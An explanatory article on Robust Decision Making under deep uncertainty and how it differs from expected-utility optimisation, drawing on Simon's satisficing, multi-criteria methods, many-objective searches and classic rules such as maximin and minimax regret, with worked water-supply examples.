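# Robust decision making as an alternative to optimising a single objective, and its use in AI systems

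## What robust decision making is and what it departs from

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a procedure for choosing a course of action when nobody can predict the future with much confidence. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research institute in California, developed it from the 1990s onwards and have since applied it to water supply, flood risk, energy, climate policy and national defence. Analysts run a computer model of the problem hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different set of assumptions about the uncertain factors. Each complete set is called a "future". They look for the conditions under which a proposed strategy fails, then change the strategy so that it fails in fewer of them. They want a strategy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if another strategy would do better in any particular one. RDM belongs to a wider family of methods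 called decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU).

### Optimising a single objective

RDM grew up in opposition to a simpler idea. Single-objective optimisation means choosing whatever scores highest on one numerical measure. Where outcomes are uncertain, the usual measure is expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes with each outcome weighted by its probability. If $u_{ij}$ is the value of strategy $i$ in future $j$, and $p_j$ is the probability of that future, then

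$$EU_i = \sum_j p_j u_{ij}$$

and the decision maker takes the strategy with the largest total.

Suppose a town has to secure its water for the next thirty years, either by continuing to draw from its river or by building a reservoir. In a wet future, the river provides 100 units of net benefit and the reservoir 70, because the town has paid for storage it hardly needs. In a dry future, the river provides none and the reservoir 60. If the town's hydrologist estimates a 20 per cent chance of a dry future, the river's expected net benefit is 80 and the reservoir's is 68, so the town keeps using the river. At 40 per cent, the figures are 60 and 66, so the town should build the reservoir. The two options tie when the chance of a dry future is one in three.

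This arithmetic is correct. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, the first full statement of RDM, grant that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold. They object to inputs like the 20 per cent. A car insurer can estimate such a probability from long records, but for regional rainfall thirty years from now, in a changing climate, the town has only models that disagree and experts who disagree about the models. If one hydrologist says 10 per cent and another says 50, the council can average them to get 30, but the river then comes out ahead by only 70 to 67, based on a probability that neither hydrologist believes.

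### Deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which can be calculated, from uncertainty, which cannot. Later writers made finer distinctions, and one common scale has four levels. At Level 1 the past is such a good guide that nobody measures the uncertainty, as with the delivery of the post. Level 2 covers problems with usable probabilities, such as which supermarket queue to join, and expected utility suits these problems. At Level 3 analysts can describe a few plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, where either there are many plausible futures and several competing accounts of how the system works, or people know only that they do not know.

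Lempert and colleagues define deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that links actions to outcomes, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Two council members could agree on every forecast and still face deep uncertainty because one cares about the water bill and the other about the fish. RAND's current web page on the field, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps essentially the same definition.

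The 2003 book gives several reasons not to use a best guess when the probabilities are unknown. Experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, so questioning them more carefully does not solve the problem. People with a stake in the outcome pick probabilities that favour the policy they already want, and over long horizons the evidence is too weak to rule those probabilities out. A plan tuned to one forecast may also do badly if that forecast is wrong. A defender of expected utility can answer much of this by proposing to elicit the probabilities better or widen the distribution until it covers the surprises. Disagreement is harder to answer this way, because the formula takes one distribution, while a water agency, its ratepayers and its regulator may each hold a different one.

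A dispute over terrorism insurance in the United States shows how one assumption can reverse the conclusion of a policy analysis. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism. Congress restored coverage in 2002 by promising to compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks. Before Congress renewed the law in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that, without the law, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND analysts let that payment vary from nothing to the whole loss, and ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain parameters. Whether the law saved money depended most on two of these, the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress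 would cover. The agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any share other than zero.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents the episode as a success for RDM. That is fair but a little generous, because a conventional analyst who had given the payment a spread of probabilities would probably have caught the error too. The RDM analysts added a chart showing how far each assumption could move before the answer changed. Members of Congress could find their own beliefs on that chart without first agreeing on them.

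### Running the analysis backwards

RDM's developers call the conventional approach "predict, then act". Analysts use the evidence to form a best estimate of the future, then recommend the action that does best under that estimate. Lempert and colleagues think that when predictions are poor or contested, the parties may argue about the projections and never get to solutions, or they may choose a solution that fails when the future differs from the forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice based on predictions can undermine trust under these conditions. These criticisms come from people who developed RDM. A few laboratory and field studies have evaluated RDM's tools, and its developers have called for many more.

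RDM instead starts with a proposed strategy, often the one an organisation was already going to adopt. Analysts search for futures in which the strategy fails and describe what those futures have in common. They give this description to the decision-makers, who then revise the strategy or accept its weakness. In the example of the town, the council would have to believe that a dry future has more than a one-in-three chance in order to give up the river and build the reservoir. The hydrologists who put that chance at 10 and 50 per cent still disagree, but the council now knows that their disagreement affects the choice, whereas one between 10 and 25 per cent would not.

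The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, went through the whole sequence. Its 2005 long-range plan relied on 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, and left out climate change. In 2007 RAND analysts tested the plan in 200 futures, and counted it as failing wherever the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120. High costs arose mainly when three things happened together: rainfall fell by a tenth or more, noticeably less of the rain reached the aquifers, and climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected. The analysts then tried revisions. One kept the same early investments, but had the agency check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too wide. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency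 chose a version with some extra early spending on recycling and on storing water for dry years, which failed in 25.

The 200 futures sample a range of assumptions that the analysts thought plausible. A different range would have given a different count, so failing in 120 of the 200 does not mean a 60 per cent chance of failure. The agency learns more from comparing plans than from the count for any one of them, since every plan was tested against the same futures.

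### The parts of the method

The parties first have to say what the problem consists of. RDM analysts sort their answers into four categories, abbreviated XLRM.

| Letter | Meaning | In the California water plan |
|---|---|---|
| X | Exogenous uncertainties: factors outside the decision makers' control | Future climate, the price of imported water |
| L | Policy levers: the actions available, which combine into strategies | Recycling, groundwater replenishment, storage, help for customers to save water |
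| R | Relationships: how outcomes follow from the levers and the uncertainties | A computer model of the region's water system |
| M | Measures: the standards by which people judge the outcome | Cost of supply and cost of shortages |

A future combines one choice of X with one choice of R. Analysts can therefore vary the model's structure as well as its numerical inputs, though Lempert and colleagues admit that structure is much harder to vary automatically. M may include several measures, and different parties may bring different ones.

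The 2003 book rests the method on four elements. First, analysts should consider many futures, from hundreds to millions, and make them as varied as the evidence allows. The book treats including an impossible future as a smaller mistake than omitting an important one, because people can examine a suspicious case and discard it later, but a strategy has no protection against a future that nobody tried. Second, analysts should look for robust strategies instead of optimal ones. A robust strategy does well enough across those futures, as judged by people with different values. The parties still have to choose what counts as "well enough" and how to measure robustness. The third element is adaptivity. Robust strategies often include rules for changing course, like the five-yearly check in California.

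The last element of robust decision making is a division of labour between people and computers. People are good at spotting patterns and inventing options, but they lose track of long chains of cause and effect. The psychologist Gary Klein, whose work the book cites, found that the simulations people run in their heads usually involve no more than three variables and six steps. A computer can follow thousands of longer chains and search them for counterexamples to a conclusion that the parties have come to favour. The parties use the results to deliberate, rather than having the computer rank the options and pick the best one, and they may revise their original objectives.

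### From combat simulations to exploratory models

This modest role for the computer came out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s. The institute was putting great effort into simulating military campaigns, and some of its staff distrusted the simulations. In April 1982 Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, and a British task force sailed for the South Atlantic. Everyone knew which forces were on their way, and the voyage left ample time for analysis, so the sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, explaining that their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody would trust. RDM's developers later concluded that the sceptics had set the wrong test, and that the models should have been judged by whether they could help the British decide which forces to bring and how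 to use them.

In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, a RAND paper for the US Army, Bankes (1992) used a fable to explain the trouble with simulations that try to include everything. The Joint Chiefs of Staff order such a simulation of combat. It has several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can complete only a few runs. Small changes sometimes have a large effect on the outcome, and nobody can fully explain why. The project fails because of its size and complexity, and work on a replacement begins immediately.

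Bankes rejected the conclusion that the model was too big, pointing out that digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions are also enormous and work very well. Engineers can check those simulations against experiments, but nobody can run such experiments for a combat model of a third world war, and adding detail does not make up for the missing check.

RDM depends on the distinction Bankes (1993) drew between consolidative and exploratory modelling in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*. A consolidative model combines the known facts and is then used in place of the real system. When too little is known to build one, a modeller has to guess at some of the mechanisms, and a run shows only how the world would behave if the guesses were right. Exploratory modelling uses many such runs, under many different guesses, to find conclusions that hold whichever guess is correct.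 Bankes had already conceded in 1992 that the space of plausible models is generally infinite, that analysts must use judgement about where to look in it, and that the result is not mathematically rigorous. When an RDM analyst reports that a strategy survived every test, the claim therefore covers only the cases the analyst examined.

In the 1990s, the company Evolving Logic wrote the first software for this kind of work to support a method it called Robust Adaptive Planning. RAND researchers were doing similar work, and they adopted the name Robust Decision Making with the 2003 book, which addressed how to choose policies today while considering the next hundred years. The aim has changed little since then. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes it as improving decisions rather than predictions.

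### Where optimisation keeps its place

RDM's developers accept that "predict, then act" works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial, and that a full RDM study is seldom worth its cost when there are few options. RDM analysts also use optimising algorithms to generate candidate strategies for testing, but they do not choose a strategy just because it is optimal under one set of assumptions. Nor do RDM's developers recommend robustness to everyone. Lempert and colleagues give the example of an entrepreneur who counts a missed fortune as failure, and who may reasonably care more about the few futures with huge gains than about the many in which a cautious plan does tolerably.

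RDM does not fit easily with machine learning. Training a model usually means optimising a single objective, with an algorithm adjusting the model's parameters to reduce the average error on a body of data. RDM was designed for groups of people who can look at a failure, argue about whether it matters and change the plan. RAND suggests that RDM's collaboration between people and machines may open the way to "empowering uses of AI", with the computer as a "prosthesis for the imagination", a phrase Bankes was already using in 1992. AI used this way helps people deliberate. It is much less clear whether RDM can guide how engineers train AI systems, or how those systems choose.

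## Choosing what is good enough on several criteria

The analysts in California counted a water plan as failing once its cost passed a set limit. RDM takes the idea of judging options against a threshold, instead of ranking them from best to worst, from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which Simon first drafted as a consultant to RAND, described a chooser who searches until he finds a satisfactory option. Simon soon named this behaviour "satisficing", which means accepting an option because it meets a set level of performance, not because it is the best.

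### A threshold and a place to stop

Simon proposed a way of choosing that requires much less calculation than optimising. The chooser divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory at a threshold, which Simon called the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychology. The chooser then examines options one at a time and takes the first with a satisfactory outcome. Economists of the time assumed that a rational person could value every outcome of every available action and then optimise, but Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this in a choice of any complexity.

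The threshold changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. If it stayed fixed, the search might never end because nothing passes, or so many options might pass that the choice depends on the order in which they appear. Simon called the principle vague and left open how to make it exact. He also allowed that a persistent chooser might respond to failure by keeping the threshold and looking for options that nobody had considered.

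Simon's main example was the sale of a house. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. These categories don't distinguish between $16,000 and $25,000, although any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon answered this objection by noting that the seller may never have both offers at once, because offers arrive in sequence and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next.

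Suppose, with invented figures at today's prices, that a seller receives one offer each week, equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and that each week on the market costs $2,000. A seller who accepts the first offer of at least $260,000 has a 40 per cent chance of selling each week, so the sale takes two and a half weeks on average. The average accepted offer is $280,000, which leaves the seller with an average of $275,000 after $5,000 of costs.

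A seller who knows these figures can work out the best possible threshold. It pays to wait another week only if the expected improvement covers the $2,000. If the threshold is $d$, in thousands of dollars, the next offer beats it with probability $(300-d)/100$, and by $(300-d)/2$ on average. The two sides balance when

$$\frac{(300-d)^2}{200} = 2, \qquad \text{so } d = 280$$

This seller holds out for at least $280,000, and on average waits five weeks and keeps $280,000 after costs. The satisficer ends up with $5,000 less, a difference of under 2 per cent. Aiming too high can cost far more. A seller who insists on at least $295,000 waits twenty weeks on average and keeps $257,500.

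In an appendix, Simon derived the general rule for the case with no weekly cost. The lowest price the seller should accept on any day equals what they can expect to receive by refusing and choosing well afterwards. If there is a deadline, the seller can calculate backwards from it. In the example, a seller in the last week accepts any offer and receives $248,000 on average after costs. One week earlier, the seller should accept anything above $248,000, and two weeks earlier, anything above about $259,500.

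Both sellers in the example accept the first offer that meets a threshold, but their thresholds come from different places. Because of the similarity, some economists treat satisficing as ordinary optimisation with the cost of searching included. Simon anticipated this view, writing that one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if people knew the cost of finding further options, but that in general they do not. The seller needs virtually complete information about future offers to set the best price.

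Suppose the market has weakened without the seller noticing, and offers now run from $180,000 to $280,000. A seller who calculated a threshold of $280,000 from last year's figures will never sell. On average, a seller with a threshold of $260,000 sells after five weeks and keeps $260,000, which by luck is the most anyone could expect in the new market. Simon advised sellers to start high, watch the offers, and adjust the price until an offer is acceptable, an approach that does not depend on such luck. An optimiser could also learn from the offers, but would first have to assign a probability to each possible change in the market.

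### Bounded rationality

Simon called the general idea bounded rationality. People try to act sensibly, but within limits on what they know, can calculate and can attend to. The term first appeared in 1957, in his book *Models of Man*, according to Competition Policy International's introduction to a reprint of the 1955 paper.

Chess illustrates the limit on calculation. A player looking eight moves ahead for each side faces about $10^{24}$ legal sequences. Simon instead took two positions from the middle of a game and searched each for a move that led to a clearly won position, whatever the opponent did. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each case. A player who has found such a move has no reason to check whether another move also wins. The model represents limits on attention by distinguishing the actions open to a person from the smaller set that the person considers.

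How well a simple rule works depends on the environment. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory, though readers often remember only the limits of the mind. Simon devoted a second paper to this structure in 1956. He imagined a creature that needs only food and wanders at random until it sees some, then heads for it. If each step brings a one-in-ten chance of sighting food, and the creature can go 100 steps without eating, it will starve before its next meal about three times in 100,000. Where food is scarcer and the chance is one in a hundred, the same creature following the same rule will starve more than a third of the time.

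### Three meanings of satisficing

Later writers applied Simon's word, "satisficing", to other ideas. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses it for rules of thumb that deliberately ignore information. In 1996 Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein simulated people judging which of two German cities is larger. Their rule, Take The Best, checks clues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, in order of reliability and stops at the first one on which the cities differ. It was as accurate as multiple regression, a standard statistical method that uses all the clues. Someone using this rule stops looking for more reasons to choose between the options, whereas Simon's house seller stops looking for more options. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, point out that someone who decides by a single overriding consideration may still be trying to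 find the best option.

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote used the word "satisficing" for a claim about what is permissible. He argued that a person may knowingly take less than the best, even when the better option requires no extra sacrifice. On this view, a seller with offers of $260,000 and $280,000 could reasonably accept the lower one if it is enough. Simon's seller, by contrast, takes the highest offer when several above the acceptance price arrive on the same day.

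RDM keeps Simon's threshold but drops his stopping rule, because its analysts compare many strategies against the same futures instead of stopping at the first that passes. RDM also does not need Slote's claim, since an analyst who knew that one strategy was better in every respect would recommend it. Schwartz and colleagues justify what they call robust satisficing by the limits of available information rather than those of the human mind. A faster computer would help Simon's chess player, but it would not let a town predict how much rain will fall in thirty years. Schwartz and colleagues concede that the robust satisficer still maximises confidence in a good enough outcome.

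Part of Simon's 1955 paper resembles RDM. In it, the chooser looks for an action whose every possible outcome is satisfactory. Few strategies would pass this test under deep uncertainty, and RDM analysts usually settle for one that passes in a wide range of futures. Simon also reported, "in the spirit of crude empiricism", that he gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options offered and tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event. RDM analysts do much the same when they revise a strategy that has failed.

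### More than one threshold

A threshold on a single scale still assumes that people can put everything they care about on that scale. Simon thought that they often cannot. He replaced the single payoff with a list, or vector, of payoffs $V_1, V_2, \dots$, and described three situations that call for one. A group may contain people who want different things. A person may be comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige, which have no common unit. Or an action may have several possible consequences, each of which then takes its own place in the list. In all three cases an option is satisfactory if

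$$V_i \ge k_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

where $k_i$ is the threshold for the payoff $V_i$. The parties, measures and futures of an RDM study match Simon's three situations closely.

Simon drew a parallel with linear programming, a mathematical method for planning under constraints. Finding a plan that stays within the available labour and steel is simpler than finding the best such plan. A threshold on the payoff is one more constraint, so someone who sets one only has to find a plan that meets all the constraints.

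Multi-criteria decision analysis, the study of choices like these, includes several ways of making them. Suppose the council of the town that needs water scores three plans out of 100 on two criteria, the water bill and the health of the river. Pumping more from the river scores 90 on the bill and 10 on the river's health. Buying all the water from a distant supplier scores 10 on the bill and 90 on the river's health. A reservoir scores 45 on both.

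| Method | How it works | Result for the town |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimality | Discard an option if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on one | All three plans remain |
| Weighted sum | Multiply each score by a weight, add up, take the highest total | Pumping or buying, depending on the weights |
| Lexicographic order | Take the best option on the most important criterion, using the next only to break ties | Pumping if the bill comes first, buying if the river does |
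| Threshold on each criterion | Reject an option that falls short on any criterion | The reservoir, if both thresholds are 40 |
| Goal programming | Set a target for each criterion and minimise the total deviation from the targets | The reservoir, if both targets are 40 and only shortfalls count |
| Outranking | Compare options in pairs; one outranks another if enough criteria favour it and it is not far worse on any | No plan outranks another, if being more than 30 points worse is too much |

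No choice of weights would lead the council to pick the reservoir. If the bill has weight $w$ and the river $1-w$, pumping scores $10 + 80w$, buying scores $90 - 80w$, and the reservoir always scores 45. With equal weights, pumping and buying both score 50, and any other weights raise one of them above 50. Yet the reservoir is the only plan that does tolerably on both criteria, and no other plan beats it on both. On a graph of the two scores, it lies below the straight line that joins the other two plans. Weber (2025), in *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, notes that weighted sums can exclude Pareto-optimal options wherever the set of options has a dent of this kind.

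A defender of weights has two good replies. First, the reservoir is worth having only because the town cannot mix the other two plans. If it could pump in half the years and buy in the other half, it would average 50 on both criteria and do better than with the reservoir. Second, if each further point on a criterion matters less than the one before, the council might add the square roots of the scores instead of the raw scores. With equal weights, the reservoir then wins by 13.4 to 12.6. The example is therefore evidence against adding up raw scores, but some other single objective might still work. The council would, however, have to agree on how quickly extra points lose value, as well as on the weights.

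People are often unsure how much weight they give to different criteria, and even less sure how much weight others give them. Schwartz and colleagues describe a seventeen-year-old using a spreadsheet to choose a college. The student gives field biology a weight of 1 and the music department and social life fractional weights, then scores each college on these criteria and adds up the weighted scores. Both the scores and the weights are guesses, partly because the student may soon lose interest in field biology. A lexicographic order is simpler, since the student picks the college with the best biology programme, but it amounts to giving biology infinite weight.

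Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and a colleague first used goal programming in 1955, to design pay for executives. The method avoids ranking every possible combination of scores, but the result depends on the targets and on how the analyst measures the distance from them. Analysts often set each target at the best score available on that criterion, which for the town is 90 on both. The reservoir then misses by a total of 90 points and each of the other plans by 80, so the reservoir ranks last. If the council looks only at the largest single miss, the reservoir ranks first, because it misses by 45 points and the others by 80.

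Using outranking methods, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy introduced in the 1960s, an analyst can conclude that two options are not comparable. If a council's members disagree about fish and water bills, this result accurately reflects their disagreement but leaves them without a decision.

If the council raises both thresholds from 40 to 50, no plan passes, and if it lowers them to 10, every plan does. Scores above a threshold also make no difference, so a plan that scores 39 and 95 fails while one that scores 40 and 40 passes. Choosing a threshold is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight, but people can often state a threshold in terms they already use, such as the highest bill that households could pay.

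### Choosing when nobody knows the weights

Weber looks for an option that holds up whatever the weights turn out to be. For any given weights, one can divide an option's weighted total by the highest total that any available option achieves. Weber calls the lowest value of this ratio, across all possible weights, the option's performance index. It seems to require endless comparisons, but Weber proves that it reduces to

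$$\rho(x) = \min_i \frac{f_i(x)}{f_i^*}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the score of option $x$ on criterion $i$, and $f_i^*$ is the best score that any option reaches on that criterion. The reason is fairly simple. If an option achieves at least half of the best score on every criterion, its weighted total is at least half of what an imaginary option with all the best scores would get, and no real option can do better than the imaginary one. The guarantee cannot be higher than the ratio on the option's weakest criterion either, because someone might put all the weight there.

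Weber recommends a Pareto-optimal option with the highest index. For the town this is the reservoir, with an index of 50 per cent against 11 per cent for each of the other plans. Whatever weights the council members hold, the reservoir gives them at least half of what their favourite plan would. But if they all accept that the bill matters at least as much as the river, the answer changes to pumping, which has the highest total, or ties for it, under every remaining set of weights.

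EPFL's *A New Paradigm for Multicriteria Decision Making* (2025), a summary from Weber's university, says that the method makes a choice defensible without agreement on the weights. One of Weber's examples gives some reason for caution. It has five options and three criteria, on which the best available scores are 24, 22 and 60. Equal weights favour an option that scores 1, 2 and 60, which is nearly worthless on two of the criteria. Weber's method favours one that scores 12, 6 and 36, with an index of 27.3 per cent. Another option scores 22, 22 and 16 but loses because its index is 26.7 per cent. Many people would accept that slightly lower guarantee for an option at or near the top on two criteria.

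The index also depends on which other options are available. Adding an option that scores 44 on the second criterion and 1 on the others would halve the winner's ratio on its weakest criterion, so it would no longer rank first, although nobody would choose the new option. Moving the zero point of a criterion's scale can also change the choice, though multiplying all the scores on that criterion by ten does not. The parties may disagree about weights, but they still need to agree on the criteria and on what counts as zero.

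### Searching before testing

RDM analysts begin with a proposed strategy or a short list of them. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) notes that such a list is hard to draw up when a problem has several conflicting objectives. The people who write it tend to include the compromises they have already thought of. *Many objective robust decision making for complex environmental systems undergoing change* (Kasprzyk, Nataraj, Reed and Lempert, 2013) presents many-objective RDM, which uses a computer search to find a wide range of Pareto-optimal strategies and then tests them across many futures.

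The search uses an evolutionary algorithm, which generates random strategies, simulates each one, and scores it separately on every objective. The algorithm keeps mainly the strategies that no other beats on all objectives, combines and alters them to produce new ones, and repeats the process, often hundreds of thousands of times. The result approximates the full set of Pareto-optimal strategies, including any in a dent that weighted sums would miss. An analyst could also find part of the set by optimising repeatedly with different weights. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, explain that each run then yields only one strategy, and that the number of runs becomes unmanageable with three or more objectives.

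The parties then use interactive charts to see how improving one objective worsens the others. They set their thresholds only after seeing these trade-offs, and they include thresholds for things nobody had thought to optimise. The analysts test the strategies against these thresholds, first under the baseline assumptions about uncertainty and then across the wider range of futures. If few or none pass, the parties can lower the thresholds or go back and change the objectives and the available actions. Simon's chooser had the same two options, to lower the aspiration level or search more widely.

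It helps to set thresholds after people have seen the trade-offs, because before then they may set thresholds that no strategy can meet. But someone who already favours a strategy can then argue for whatever thresholds it passes, just as they could argue for weights that favour it. The charts at least show everyone else which strategies each threshold rules out.

Kasprzyk and colleagues developed the method using the water supply of a city in the Lower Rio Grande Valley in Texas. In an early account, *Many-Objective Robust Decision Making for Water Supply Portfolio Planning Under Deep Uncertainty* (2012), the strategies are portfolios of market-based ways to obtain water, and the objectives include cost and reliability. According to Singh and colleagues, accounting for robustness dramatically changed both the preferred way of setting up the problem and the strategies worth considering. They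 also cite a study of aircraft design with ten objectives that found two families of designs that earlier work using goal programming had missed.

Singh and colleagues tried the method on a standard test case. A town earns money from activities that pollute a shallow lake, and has to decide how much pollution to release each year. In the version that Bartholomew and Kwakkel use, the pollution in the lake changes according to

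$$X_{t+1} = X_t + a_t + Y_t + \frac{X_t^q}{1+X_t^q} - bX_t$$

Here $X_t$ is the pollution in the lake in year $t$, $a_t$ is the town's release, $Y_t$ is the natural inflow, and $bX_t$ is the pollution that leaves the lake. The fraction is the pollution that the sediment returns to the water, and $q$ determines how steeply it rises. If pollution passes a critical level, the lake tips into a polluted state and does not recover unless people clean it up. Singh and colleagues found that the strategy with the highest expected utility hid important trade-offs between phosphorus in the lake and economic benefit. It also did much worse on every objective when they varied the assumptions behind it.

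A weakness of many-objective RDM is that it searches for strategies in a single reference future. In the lake study by Bartholomew and Kwakkel, the reference lake loses 42 per cent of its pollution a year, close to the top of a plausible range of 10 to 45 per cent. Strategies that are Pareto-optimal in a lake that loses pollution this quickly may do badly in others. Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared the original method with two successors. One repeats the search in four more futures, chosen because the first set of strategies failed there. The other scores every candidate across 50 futures during the search, and so optimises robustness directly.

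They ran each method on three versions of the problem, which differed in how often the town could adjust its releases, and tested all the resulting strategies in the same 10,000 futures. A strategy's robustness on each objective was the share of those futures in which it met the threshold. They then pooled the strategies for each version and kept only those that no other strategy beat on robustness. Adding up the three versions gives these totals:

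| Where the search took place | Strategies found | Strategies kept after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| One reference future (the original method) | 248 | 9 |
| Five futures, searched separately | 613 | 109 |
| Fifty futures at once | 35 | 35 |

Nearly all the strategies from the original method dropped out, which is strong evidence, at least for this lake, that testing for robustness after the search is no substitute for considering it during the search. However, considering it during the search gave a worse range of trade-offs in the reference future when the town had to fix its releases in advance. On Bartholomew and Kwakkel's measure of that range, where higher is better, the original method scored 0.283, the search in five futures 0.268, and the search across fifty only 0.053. A town that was confident about its lake would have done much better with the original method than with the search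 across fifty futures.

Searching across fifty futures did not always give the most robust results either. When the town could change its releases only once every ten years, searching five futures separately did better at keeping the lake clean. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think this is probably because the sample of fifty happened to encourage heavier pollution, whereas the separate searches had concentrated on difficult futures. They regard searching five futures separately as a pragmatic compromise, because it loses little performance in the reference future and needs a reasonable amount of computation.

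## How robustness is measured

The lake study ranked strategies by the share of 10,000 futures in which each met its thresholds. Analysts also measure robustness in other ways, and a strategy that ranks first on one measure may rank last on another. Some of these measures date from the early 1950s, when statisticians and economists proposed rules for choosing without probabilities.

Suppose the town that needs water has three new plans. Plan A keeps drawing on the river, plan B adds a small reservoir, and plan C builds a desalination plant, whose water is worth more when other sources run short. The invented figures below give each plan's net benefit in five futures, ordered from wettest to driest.

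| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Future 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 62 | 62 |

### Rules for choosing without probabilities

The oldest rule carries the name of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If nobody has a reason to think one future likelier than another, the rule treats them all as equally likely. The council then picks the plan with the highest average,

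$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j u_{ij}$$

where $u_{ij}$ is again the value of strategy $i$ in future $j$, and $n$ is the number of futures. Plan A wins with an average of 63, just ahead of B with 62 and well ahead of C with 54.8. This is expected utility with equal probabilities filled in.

The statistician Abraham Wald judged each option by its worst result. Under this rule, known as maximin, the council picks the plan with the highest value of

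$$\min_j u_{ij}$$

The worst results are 10 for A, 40 for B and 50 for C, so the council builds C, the desalination plant. Only the worst result counts, so the council would still have to pick C if B's result were a million in each of the first four futures.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best result and the worst:

$$\alpha \max_j u_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\min_j u_{ij}$$

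The decision maker chooses $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses optimism. At 0 the rule is the same as Wald's, and at 1 it depends only on each plan's best result. In the example, the rule selects plan C if $\alpha$ is below about 0.51 and plan A if it is higher. It never selects plan B, for the same reason that no set of weights could select the reservoir in the earlier example.

Plan B does win under the rule that Leonard Savage, another statistician, published in 1951. Savage's rule uses regret, the gap in a given future between a strategy's result and the best result any available strategy would have achieved there:

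$$r_{ij} = \max_k u_{kj} - u_{ij}$$

In future 1 the best plan pays 100, so B has a regret of 30 there. The council picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 52 for A, 30 for B and 50 for C.

Regret suits a council that expects voters to ask afterwards why it did not choose a different plan. Awkwardly, though, losing a plan that the council was not going to choose can change its choice among the others. If a court forbids plan A, the best results in the five futures become 70, 70, 65, 65 and 62. B's largest regret is then 22 and C's is 20, so the council switches from B to C.

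### Counting the futures that are good enough

Thresholds entered these rules in the 1960s. Martin Starr, an American management scientist, proposed what became known as the domain criterion: prefer the option that meets a threshold over the largest part of the space of plausible futures. As McPhail, Maier and colleagues explain in *Robustness Metrics* (2018), analysts often simplify this to the fraction of sampled futures in which an option passes. If $t$ is the threshold, that fraction is

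$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,j : u_{ij} \ge t\,\}$$

where the symbol # means "the number of". RDM analysts commonly use this share, and the California study used it when it counted a water plan's failures among 200 futures. They also use a version based on regret, which is the share of futures where $r_{ij}$ is no larger than some cut-off $c$.

The next table applies the main rules to the town's three plans.

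| Measure | A | B | C | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff (Laplace) | 63 | 62 | 54.8 | A |
| Lowest payoff (Wald) | 10 | 40 | 50 | C |
| Largest regret, where lower is better (Savage) | 52 | 30 | 50 | B |
| Futures at or above 80 | 3 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Futures at or above 60 | 3 | 4 | 2 | B |
| Futures at or above 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | C |

The council can arrive at any of the three plans by moving the threshold. Changing a cut-off on regret also changes which plan leads. B leads at 25, with four acceptable futures, but A leads at 10, with three. An analyst can show this dependence by reporting the range of thresholds over which each plan leads. Here C leads for thresholds above 40 and up to 50, B for those above 50 and up to 65, and A for those above 65. A council undecided between 55 and 60 does not need to settle the question, because B leads at both, but moving from 50 to 55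 changes the leading plan from C to B.

The sampling of futures matters just as much. Suppose the analyst splits the driest future into four by varying the date at which the drought begins, and the date makes no difference to the payoffs. At a threshold of 60, A now passes in three of the eight futures, B in four and C in five, so the choice moves from B to C without any new information about the town's water. Laplace's rule has the same problem, since the averages become 43.1, 53.8 and 57.5. Counting futures equally resembles giving them equal probabilities, which is one reason critics doubt that RDM avoids probabilities.

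Repeating a future does not affect Wald's rule or Savage's, because they depend only on extreme results, but adding a single new future can. If the analyst adds one in which a fault shuts down the desalination plant, giving C a result of 5 and the others 60, C's worst result falls to 5 and the council picks B under Wald's rule.

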